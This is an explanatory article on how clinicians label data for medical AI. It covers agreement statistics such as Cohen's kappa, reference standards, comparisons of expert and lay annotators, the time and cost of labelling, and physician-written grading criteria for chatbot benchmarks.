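# Expert annotation in biomedical AI: clinician time, disagreement and label quality

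## What is a medical label, and how is agreement on it measured?

In medical artificial intelligence (AI), a label is the answer attached to a piece of data, such as "pneumothorax" for a chest X-ray, an outline around a tumour on a scan, or "incorrect" for a chatbot's reply to a clinical question. A model learns from the labels in a training set, and its developers measure its accuracy by counting how often its outputs match the labels in a separate test set. The people who supply labels are called annotators, or readers when they label images. Most are doctors or other clinicians, and they often disagree about the same case, so anyone who relies on a set of labels needs to know how the labels were produced and how far the annotators agreed.

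*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. Suppose one of these X-rays comes from a patient with a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. Three radiologists examine it separately, without seeing each other's answers or any clinical information about the patient. Each looks for 22 findings, draws a box around any that appear, and adds an overall impression such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". The labelling software rejects contradictions, such as a box on a film labelled "no finding". In this example, two of the radiologists mark a pneumothorax and the third sees nothing.

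If the film is one of the 15,000 in the training set, the collection keeps all three opinions, and whoever trains a model has to decide how to merge them. A majority vote, which the collection uses for its own counts, would label the film as showing a pneumothorax. If the film is one of the 3,000 in the test set, two more experienced radiologists review the three readings, discuss the disagreement and settle on one answer, and the collection includes only that answer. They might decide that the faint line at the edge of the lung is a fold of skin. A model that reports a pneumothorax would then be marked wrong, even if the patient had one.

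### Kinds of label

The pneumothorax label is a class because it marks the finding as either present or absent. A grade puts a finding on an ordered scale, such as a tumour grade from 1, for cells that look nearly normal, to 3, for cells that look highly abnormal. A mask marks which pixels of an image (or voxels, their three-dimensional equivalent) belong to an organ or lesion, and requires far more drawing than a box.

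Some labels describe a patient's overall condition. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each gave a severity score to the same 60 sets of patient measurements. Each set had six numbers: two drug doses, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The scale ran from A, a relatively stable patient, to E, severe cardiovascular instability.

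A newer kind of label is a verdict on a chatbot's answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge the answers that five language models gave to 3,800 exam-style questions. The physicians could mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect", or choose "abstain" if the question was outside their expertise. An answer too vague to judge counted as incorrect.

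These labels differ in how well they can be checked against something other than the annotators' judgement. A CT scan can usually settle whether a patient has a pneumothorax, but no test can show whether an intensive-care patient was truly a C or a D. Sylolypavan and colleagues had to use later events instead, matching A to patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and E to patients who died within it.

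### True state, recorded label and reference standard

The true state is whether the patient actually has, for example, air around the lung. The recorded label is what an annotator wrote down. The reference standard is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they test a model. It may come from one reader, a panel, or something more independent. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer, lists tissue samples, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan and the patient's later outcome among the options. In the Vietnamese test set, the reference standard is the consensus of five radiologists who all looked at the same film.

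Many researchers call the reference standard "ground truth". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises against the phrase because it implies that somebody knows the absolute truth, when the label may be uncertain. Under the checklist, imaging studies should also report who the annotators were, what instructions they had and how much they varied. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a review from September 2026, found that 13 of 16 guideline documents ask researchers to define the reference standard or describe the annotation.

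Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, a test or a model does against a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who are correctly called positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who are correctly called negative. If 10 of 100 patients have a pneumothorax and a reader finds 8 of them, the reader's sensitivity is 80%. If the reader correctly clears 81 of the other 90, the specificity is 90%.

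Both figures depend on the reference standard, and dental X-rays show how much. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews research on inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In one study of human cadaver jaws, where microscopy of the tissue could establish which roots were diseased, readers of a single digital X-ray view had a sensitivity of 0.27, meaning they missed nearly three-quarters of the diseased roots. With cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, sensitivity was 0.89.

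Yet of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 33 used a person's reading of the same image the model received as the reference standard. A high score in such a study means that the model agrees with the reader, but it doesn't show how much disease both missed. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people who read the same X-rays. In another study, the same family of systems had a sensitivity of 47.9% against specialists who read CT scans without seeing the X-ray results. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients (the first had only 20 X-rays), so the reference standard can't explain the whole gap. The cadaver result is stronger evidence that, for this disease, a label read from a flat X-ray is a poor substitute for the true state.

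Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the patients' true states. A reader who occasionally mislabels a film by accident, regardless of the type of patient, produces random label noise. Noise that follows a pattern is called label bias. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disorder of the heart's smallest vessels. Doctors underdiagnose it, and researchers believe it mainly affects women, so the false "healthy" labels are concentrated among women.

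Petersen and colleagues define label bias strictly, as any error that is not completely random within a given group of patients. By that definition, a reader who catches every large pneumothorax but misses small ones produces label bias, even if the errors affect men and women equally. Both random errors and bias affect models trained on the labels.

### Measuring agreement

Measuring label noise directly requires some information about the true state, which most data sets lack. Agreement is easier to measure because it needs only two people's labels for the same cases. The simplest measure is the share of cases that both people labelled the same way, but it can be misleadingly high when a finding is rare. In the Vietnamese training set, only 58 of 15,000 films had a pneumothorax marked by most of their readers. Two readers who never marked a pneumothorax would agree on every film without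 finding a single case.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two annotators would be expected to match if each kept to their usual proportion of positive answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is the annotators' actual gain over chance agreement divided by the largest gain possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

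Suppose two readers check the same 100 films for a finding and agree on 90. Of the other 10, each reader marks 5 that the other does not. Kappa still depends on how many films both readers marked.

| | Commoner finding | Rarer finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers mark it | 10 films | 2 films |
| Only the first reader marks it | 5 films | 5 films |
| Only the second reader marks it | 5 films | 5 films |
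| Neither marks it | 80 films | 88 films |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.745 | 0.870 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.23 |

With the more common finding, each reader marks 15 films and leaves 85 unmarked. By chance, both would mark 0.15 × 0.15 of the films and both would leave 0.85 × 0.85 unmarked, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. With the rarer finding, each reader marks 7 films. Chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.870, and kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or about 0.23.

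Kappa is lower for the rarer finding because two readers who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most films by chance. That leaves little room for improvement over chance, and the same 10 disagreements use up most of it. Of the films the first reader marks, the second reader also marks 10 out of 15 for the more common finding, but only 2 out of 7 for the rarer one.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, use real data from dogs to show that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs for an inherited abnormality and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but nearly all of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the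 data so that "no" was about as common as "yes", but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises their objections that annotators do not guess on every case, and that kappa gives skilled readers no credit for correctly recognising that most patients are healthy. The objection has force, but a low kappa for a rare finding often reflects real disagreement about that finding. Kowalska and colleagues also calculated agreement for each answer separately, by doubling the number of cases on which both examiners gave that answer and dividing by the total number of times either of them gave it. Agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". The purpose of the examination was to identify dogs that should not breed, and the examiners could hardly agree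 on which dogs those were, but the overall agreement of 88% conceals this. Kappa cannot support a comparison between two data sets if the finding is common in one and rare in the other. It is best read next to the plain percentage and the separate figures for positive and negative cases.

Other measures deal with labels that do not fit the two-person, yes-or-no pattern:

- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, by working out what share of all possible pairs of annotators agree on each case, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters*.
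- Krippendorff's alpha copes with missing labels and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one, which suits grades and scores. Philipp and colleagues used it for their physicians' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard, and got 0.208, a low figure.
- The Dice score compares two masks: it is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their two areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that have 80 pixels in common score 160/200, or 0.8. The calculation ignores the background, on which any two masks of a small tumour would agree almost everywhere.

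None of these statistics measures accuracy. Kowalska and colleagues point out that kappa can be high because both annotators are right or because both make the same mistakes. Two dentists who read the same flat X-ray may agree closely about a tooth whose disease the film does not show. Label bias that all the annotators share will not show up as disagreement.

Authors often translate kappa into words, but they don't all use the same scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how people read ultrasound traces of blood flow, sets out two popular scales. On the older one, by Landis and Koch, the 0.61 in the table above is "substantial" agreement and the 0.23 is "fair". On the stricter one, by McHugh, they are "moderate" and "minimal". Sylolypavan and colleagues used terms from both scales. They trained one model on each consultant's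 severity scores, ran all 11 models on the same new patients and measured how far the models agreed. They called an average Cohen's kappa of 0.255 "minimal", but gave a lower Fleiss' kappa of 0.236, for the same predictions, the more favourable label "fair".

McHugh justified the stricter scale in 2012 by arguing that "substantial" is too generous for a kappa of 0.61 in health care, and that readers should place little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. The caution is sensible, but McHugh wrongly took a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60 to mean that 40% to 50% of the data are wrong. In the table above, the readers differ on 10 films in 100 for the more common finding, where kappa is 0.61. A fixed cut-off also does not account for how much kappa changes with the frequency of the finding. When two studies report agreement, it is safer to compare the numbers and how common the finding was in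 each than to rely on adjectives such as "substantial".

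## Why does labelling medical data need trained clinicians?

Most people could trace forceps in a surgical photograph, and after a short lesson many could trace a lung on a chest X-ray. Far fewer could tell whether a pale patch in that lung is pneumonia, or judge how ill the patient is and what to do next. These harder labels require knowledge of anatomy, familiarity with harmless things that look like disease, and information about the patient that the image doesn't contain. Researchers have mostly tested non-experts on the easier labels, often with good results.

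### Outlining instruments and organs

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 paid annotators outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images, a task that involved no disease. Of these annotators, 708 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 156 worked for four professional labelling companies. Their instructions were either a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures.

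The longer text alone made no measurable difference. Adding pictures reduced the odds of a severe error (an outline with a Dice score of 0) to 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. The choice of annotator had an even larger effect. Under the same conditions, a company annotator's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. The company annotators label images for a living, so their advantage probably came more from practice and motivation than from medical knowledge.

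An instrument has an edge that anyone can see, but some organs don't. Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, asked 15 readers to outline structures on 53 chest X-rays from an intensive care unit. Five were medical students with at least four years of university behind them and some training on 50 X-rays. The other ten were radiologists, half of them with less than five years' experience. Three further senior radiologists agreed on the reference masks. The average Dice scores were:

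| Structure | Medical students | Junior radiologists | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Superior vena cava | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The students did almost as well as the senior radiologists on the lung and heart, but much worse on the superior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the upper body to the heart. Its borders are hard to see on an X-ray, so a reader has to know where it should run. But experience didn't guarantee good work. One junior radiologist ignored the instructions for the lung and lowered the group's average, and the most experienced reader was only average on most structures.

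The comparison somewhat favours the senior radiologists, because people with similar training drew the reference masks from the same X-rays. It also provides little evidence about lay annotators, since even the least experienced readers had spent years studying medicine.

### Marking a finding

Normal anatomy can look like disease. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends that look like gaps on an X-ray and can be mistaken for fractures. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, Nagy, Marterer and colleagues (2022) recruited nine medical students and one high-school student, none of whom had specific experience with children's wrist X-rays. Some marked growth plates, small wrist bones and even a cast as fractures.

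The students worked alone or in pairs as seven raters, each labelling 100 X-rays a day for ten working days. Paediatric radiologists went over the mistakes every day with six of the raters. Nagy and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of fractures found with the share of marks that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for the six raters with feedback rose from 0.61 on the first day to 0.97 on the last. The high-school student, who had no medical training, reached 0.96.

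The seventh rater, a medical student who received no feedback until the end, went from 0.65 to 0.80 and missed 379 fractures over the ten days, while none of the others missed more than 117. A single student is a weak control group, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the feedback accounted for much of the difference.

The students were less accurate at marking how far a fracture extended. The overlap between their boxes and the radiologists' boxes (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes covered) rose only from 0.27 to 0.53. The detection scores may be slightly too high, because the radiologists accepted a student's answer whenever they couldn't decide. The radiologists still checked every image, so the students assisted rather than replaced them.

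A smaller experiment appears to show that medical training is unnecessary. In *Development and evaluation of a 3D annotation software*, Bendazzoli, Brusini and colleagues (2020) asked three radiologists and three people with an engineering background to watch a 15-minute video and then outline COVID-19 damage on CT scans. The engineers' average Dice score was 0.72 and the radiologists' was 0.69, measured against masks that a different team of radiologists had drawn.

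There were only ten scans, and the scores varied far more from scan to scan than between the groups, so the engineers' small lead means little. Both groups also corrected outlines that the software had proposed. When Bendazzoli and colleagues merged each group's masks by majority vote, the two merged masks had a Dice score of 0.85 with each other, higher than either group's score against the reference. They concluded that the software had drawn everyone towards similar answers. The engineers' result therefore applies to correcting a proposed outline, which is easier than finding the damage unaided.

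In both lung studies, doctors had already diagnosed the patients, so the annotators only had to decide where the disease was. Every patient in the CT experiment had COVID-19. Multusch and colleagues included only patients whose pneumonia had been confirmed by examination, laboratory tests and three radiologists, and the annotators knew this.

### Naming what an image shows

A pale patch on a chest X-ray may be pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, and a doctor often needs the patient's symptoms and blood tests to tell which. A lay annotator has neither that information nor the training to use it. Two studies of online crowds come closest to testing this kind of label, but both asked people to classify a visible feature rather than diagnose a patient.

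In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a phone app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical data. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks on a lung ultrasound that can indicate heart failure, pneumonia or inflammatory lung disease. They classified each clip as having no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged B-lines. The app showed them the correct answer on some clips and counted only the opinions of users who had recently been right at least 80% of the time. Of 426 users, 114 met that standard.

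The crowd's most popular answer matched the consensus of six experts on 87.9% of 198 test clips, while the individual experts matched it on 85.0% on average. This comparison favours the experts, because each of them had a vote in the consensus. When Duggan and colleagues left out each expert's own vote, the experts' average fell to 80.8% and the crowd scored 87.4%.

However, the crowd's overall accuracy was high partly because 70% of the test clips showed no B-lines, and it was almost perfect on those. On the 36 clips with separate B-lines, the subtler sign, it was right only half the time. Individual experts averaged 64%, but with so few clips the difference could be due to chance. The crowd might have scored below the experts on a data set with more disease.

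Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) later found similar results with blood cells in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*. They asked people to identify blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. After a few minutes of examples and practice, 360 Mechanical Turk workers were right 65% of the time on average. Averaging the workers' answers for each image, about 74 per image, raised accuracy to 82%. Accuracy reached 85% when the researchers first used images with known answers to correct each worker's answers for over- or underconfidence. On the app that Duggan and colleagues used, the pooled answers were 88% accurate, or 97% with the correction.

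These figures are impressive, given that the participants were individually wrong about a third of the time. But Epping and colleagues used only images on which three specialists had independently agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a crowd would classify cells on which specialists disagree, and doctors have to classify those too.

The app's users weren't a typical sample of the public either. In the ultrasound study, 45% of them reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the opinions that counted. Most of the blood-cell annotators on the app who gave an occupation were studying or working in health care. Both research teams included staff of Centaur Labs, which makes the app and has an interest in the results. Both crowds also depended on experts for the known answers used to train them and to filter or correct their opinions. A crowd can extend expert labels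 to many more images, but only after experts have labelled a small first set.

### Judging severity and treatment

None of these experiments tested lay people on judging how ill a patient was or which treatment to give. Because there is no direct comparison, the argument for using clinicians for these judgements rests on what the judgements involve.

The severity scores from the Glasgow intensive-care consultants are an example. A normal blood pressure is reassuring in most patients, but much less so in one who needs large doses of a drug to maintain it. An annotator who reads the six numbers separately would miss this. Similarly, a lay person can judge whether a chatbot's answer is clear, but not whether the dose it recommends would be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

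Even specialists find it difficult to grade how severe an injury is. *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset* (Rudie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of scans from 4,274 patients, organised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Radiologists graded injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys on a five-point scale that helps surgeons decide whether to operate. Because radiologists are known to agree poorly on these grades, the organisers merged them into two groups, low (1 to 3) and high (4 and 5).

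### Why a medical degree is not enough

Large language models can now extract labels from radiology reports, as Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*. But many projects still recruit clinicians and have to decide which ones. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 members of Google's medical-imaging teams about how they chose clinicians. Some projects accepted trainees, others wanted fully trained doctors, and some required certification in a particular specialty.

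The most qualified annotators didn't always produce the best labels. In one project on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, the best annotator was an optometrist rather than a glaucoma specialist. A clinical specialist on the team thought that non-specialists tended to follow the written guidelines, while experts disregarded them and trusted their instincts.

Labelling also differs from clinical work. An eye doctor normally assesses glaucoma risk using eye pressure, vision tests and family history, but the annotators had only a photograph of the retina. The team therefore asked them 11 questions about specific features of the optic nerve before asking for an overall risk. Doctors in a clinic may also concentrate on the most serious problem. Some annotators did the same and left out milder disease, which a screening model needs to learn to recognise.

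Unclear instructions can ruin good annotators' work. One pathology team found that half its annotators had understood a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless. The Google teams responded by testing their guidelines on a few annotators, looking at the cases with the most disagreement and rewriting the text. The finished guidelines ran from 2 to 87 pages. But Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of the competitions registered with the main medical-image-computing society over two years had not reported any labelling instructions, so outsiders can't tell what those annotators were asked to do.

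Many projects also test their annotators. All the Google teams had annotators label a small set of cases with known answers, and often gave extra training to those who did badly. The RSNA project invited only radiologists with specialist training or professional experience in abdominal trauma. It gave them a written guide, a video and, where relevant, the grading scale, followed by 12 training cases, of which they had to pass at least 9 to continue.

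VQ4PEDB, a Canadian-led database of lung scans for detecting blood clots, first recruited eight nuclear medicine fellows, doctors training in that specialty, to outline areas of the lung with reduced blood flow (Jabbarpour, Moulton and colleagues, 2025, *On the construction of a large-scale database*). Each fellow worked through 49 patients for training and another 49 as a check. Five of the eight then left the project, either because their work was unsatisfactory or because their schedules didn't allow them to continue. Jabbarpour and colleagues don't say how many left for each reason, so the dropout rate can't be treated as a failure rate. It still shows that a project may need to recruit many more specialists than it will keep.

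An entry test can't catch someone who stops paying attention later. One Google team mixed cases with known answers into the normal work and found an annotator who labelled unusually fast and marked almost everything as healthy. The annotator's overall accuracy looked acceptable because disease was rare, but sensitivity was close to zero. The team removed the annotator and all of that person's labels. The other three teams relied on spot checks, partly because cases with reliable answers were expensive to obtain.

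### What regulators expect

In the United States, the main document on this subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. In it, the FDA asks developers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard comes from clinicians, developers should also describe how they collected and combined the opinions, and how much the clinicians varied. According to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and the FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publication plans. Even when final, FDA guidance is a non-binding recommendation.

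Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Developers must also manage annotation and labelling properly. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

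Article 10 doesn't require annotators to be doctors. A developer could use students or crowd workers, but would have to show that their labels were good enough for the device's purpose, normally by checking them against experts' labels.

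## How much clinician time and money does labelling take?

Labelling one case can take a clinician less than a minute or several hours, depending mainly on how much drawing the label requires. According to two reviews of medical-imaging research cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), papers rarely report the labelling time per image and almost never report the total cost of labelling a data set.

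### Time per case

The most precise figures come from VQ4PEDB, the lung-scan database, because its labelling software timed the annotators as they outlined areas with reduced blood flow and graded how likely a clot was. Jabbarpour and colleagues report an average of 3.5 minutes per study and 82.5 hours in total for 1,500 studies. The median was only 1.7 minutes, probably because 669 of the scans were normal and had nothing to outline. A budget based on the median would therefore cover only about half of the annotation time.

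The total of 82.5 hours understates the work. Jabbarpour and colleagues excluded times above 1,000 seconds as outliers. The total also can't include much of the training, because at 3.5 minutes each, 82.5 hours is only enough for about 1,415 readings, roughly one per study. If each of the eight fellows labelled 98 training and checking scans at the later average speed, this took another 46 hours.

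Masks of whole organs take far longer. *WORD* (Luo, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 150 abdominal CT scans, each with 159 to 330 cross-sections. An oncologist with seven years' experience outlined 16 organs on each scan by hand, which took roughly 1.2 to 2.6 hours per scan. A second oncologist, with more than 20 years' experience, then spent 0.4 to 1.0 hours per scan correcting the outlines and discussing any disagreements with the first. Their combined work comes to between 240 and 540 hours for all 150 scans.

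Li, Yuille and Zhou (2025), in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, give a much higher figure for AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a collection of 9,262 CT scans. They estimate that a trained radiologist needs 30 to 60 minutes per organ, and that drawing all 251,323 masks by hand would take about 247,000 hours. Instead, AI models drew the first versions, and ten radiologists concentrated on correcting the most important ones.

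| Task | Time per case | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and grade a lung scan (Jabbarpour and colleagues) | 3.5 minutes on average; median 1.7 | Software log |
| Outline one organ on a CT scan (Li and colleagues) | 30–60 minutes | Estimate from experience and an earlier paper |
| Outline 16 organs on a CT scan (Luo and colleagues) | 1.2–2.6 hours | Project team's rough figure |
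| The same 16 organs, with checking and discussion | 1.6–3.6 hours | Project team's rough figure |

The two organ figures are hard to reconcile. Outlining 16 organs in 1.2 to 2.6 hours works out to about 5 to 10 minutes per organ. At that speed, the AbdomenAtlas masks would take 19,000 to 41,000 hours, rather than 247,000. Some of the gap may be real, because the two collections cover different structures and may have been outlined to different standards. But the higher figure assumes nearly an hour per mask, the top of Li and colleagues' own range, and they give it to show how much work their AI-assisted method saved. The lower figure is a more credible guide to manual outlining because it comes from a team that outlined every organ by hand.

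### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants a yes-or-no label, "clot" or "no clot", for 10,000 lung scans. The number of hours it must pay for is:

hours = [(cases + relabelled cases) × minutes per case × readers + disputed cases × minutes per dispute] / 60

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to work for AI labs, offers doctors $130 to $180 an hour (midpoint $155) in an undated job listing, *Medical Expert*. The listing is for doctors with at least two years of clinical practice in the United States.

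The example uses the average of 3.5 minutes per scan from VQ4PEDB. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions. The company changes its definition of a positive scan partway through, so the readers have to label the first 2,000 scans again. Any two readers disagree on 20% of the scans, and another doctor settles the disagreements once, at the end, taking five minutes for each.

| | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
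|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 583 hours | 1,167 hours | 1,750 hours |
| Relabelling | 117 hours | 233 hours | 350 hours |
| Adjudication | 0 hours | 167 hours | 250 hours |
| Total | 700 hours | 1,567 hours | 2,350 hours |
| Cost at $155 an hour | $109,000 | $243,000 | $364,000 |

Adding a second reader more than doubles the cost, because disagreements between the two readers also have to be adjudicated. Adding a third raises the number of disputed scans from 2,000 to 3,000. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs of readers disagree, so if pairs disagree on 20% of scans on average, 30% of scans have a split answer. With three readers, the company could accept the majority answer instead of adjudicating, which would save 250 hours, worth about $39,000.

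Using only one doctor is cheap, but the company could not know that a second doctor would have labelled 2,000 of the scans differently.

Relabelling can take much longer than in this example. If an unclear question spoiled half the labels, as in Google's pathology project, relabelling 5,000 scans with three readers would take 875 hours instead of 350.

The type of label affects the cost even more than the number of readers does. If the company wanted masks of 16 organs on 10,000 CT scans, they would take 19,000 hours to draw and 7,000 hours to check, based on the middle of Luo and colleagues' ranges. At $155 an hour, that is about $4 million. These budgets exclude training, software, project management and the recruiter's fee.

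### Fitting the work around patients

Doctors may not have time to label data even if a project can pay them. The 2,350 hours for three readers are more than a year of full-time work for one person. Ten doctors each working four hours a week would need 59 weeks.

Kim and colleagues regard clinicians' time as the main limit on labelling in hospitals. At the National Medical Center in Seoul, two ophthalmologists marked signs of diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina. A model selected the images that seemed most useful to label next, and the researchers retrained it after each batch. This cycle could have continued for as long as the model kept improving, but the two doctors only had time for eight batches of 50 images, which brought the labelled set from 81 images to 481.

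Patients already face a shortage of these same specialists. Kim and colleagues report that only about half of eligible patients in South Korea receive early screening for diabetic eye disease on schedule. If doctors label images during hours they would otherwise spend in clinic, they have less time for patients, and the hourly rate doesn't account for that loss. Software can shorten some of the work, but someone with the right training still has to check the result.

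### From labelling images to writing grading criteria

A labelled X-ray can be used to test any number of models, but a chatbot's replies change with every new version, so a doctor's verdict on an old reply may not apply to the new one. If Philipp and colleagues had added a sixth language model to their study, their physicians would have had to judge its replies as well.

AI companies have responded by asking doctors to write grading criteria in advance, which software can then apply to any reply. OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical chatbots. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. It has 48,562 different criteria,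 or nearly ten per conversation. For a message about chest pain, a criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance.

A language model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, so once the criteria exist, testing another model takes no further physician time. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that language models also generated most of the conversations, with input from physicians. The physicians therefore worked mainly on the criteria. For 3,671 of the conversations, several physicians also validated 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as referring an emergency to hospital.

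OpenAI's next test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), used more physician time per example. It measures how well models handle the tasks clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations using a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and in about a third of the examples they deliberately tried to make the model fail. At least three physicians then wrote and revised the criteria for each example over three phases.

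OpenAI chose the 525 examples in the finished test from 15,079 candidates, or about 29 for each one kept. It selected them for their quality, how well they represented clinical work and how badly its recent models did on them. If a physician spent just ten minutes on each candidate, which is a guess, the conversations alone would have taken about 2,500 hours. The size of the final test is clearly a poor guide to the labour behind it.

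OpenAI also had physicians answer all 525 tasks themselves, working in their own specialties with web access and no time limit. The closest available guide to the cost comes from biology. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer research-level questions for OpenAI's use. Each answer took about two hours. At that speed and $155 an hour, 525 answers would cost about $163,000.

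Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that the physicians' answers scored 43.7%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, scored 48.1% on its own and 59.0% as part of ChatGPT for Clinicians. The examples were unusually hard for OpenAI's models, so the choice of examples doesn't explain the models' lead over the physicians. But the test rewards answers that cover a list of points, and doctors don't usually write that way.

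OpenAI gave a similar caveat about the original HealthBench, where the same shift had happened within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers of newer models scored higher than the doctors' answers. If this holds outside such tests, an AI company gains less from paying doctors to write example answers, and relatively more from paying them to write grading criteria or correct specific mistakes.

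Automatic grading doesn't remove the need for clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that built its own medical assistant, had two language models grade the same 525 answers. The average score was 62.7% from one model and 65.9% from the other. Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend that clinicians also grade a sample of the answers, to find out which model's grades are closer to expert judgement.

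Some newer tests require less judgement. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated health-record system and checks its work at 670 points. Software can directly check whether the model changed a record correctly, but grading its reasoning and written notes still requires criteria.

### Pay and working conditions

Mercor's rate for doctors is above its average for all professions. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company's website listed an average of $86 an hour, and that its contractors received about $2 million a day in total. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026), a short rewrite of another outlet's report, said the average had reached $110 by October. It also mentioned a radiologist who did data work alongside a medical job and earned about as much in an hour as another contractor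 did in a week. These advertised rates and individual cases don't show how many paid hours a doctor can get.

*训练大模型的医生干不动了* ("The doctors who train large models can't keep going"), published in August 2026 by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, features interviews with three people with medical training who had done labelling work under different arrangements. All three used false names. They had also left their jobs, so they may be more critical than people who stayed.

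The first annotator had spent three years at a company in Hangzhou, extracting diagnoses, drugs, operations and outcomes from hospital records. A new patient needed 10 to 20 labels, which took two or three minutes. A patient with a long history could need more than 60, which could take over 20 minutes. The annotator's base pay was 10,000 yuan a month (roughly $1,400), or about 20,000 yuan with bonuses, earned by working until after ten at night.

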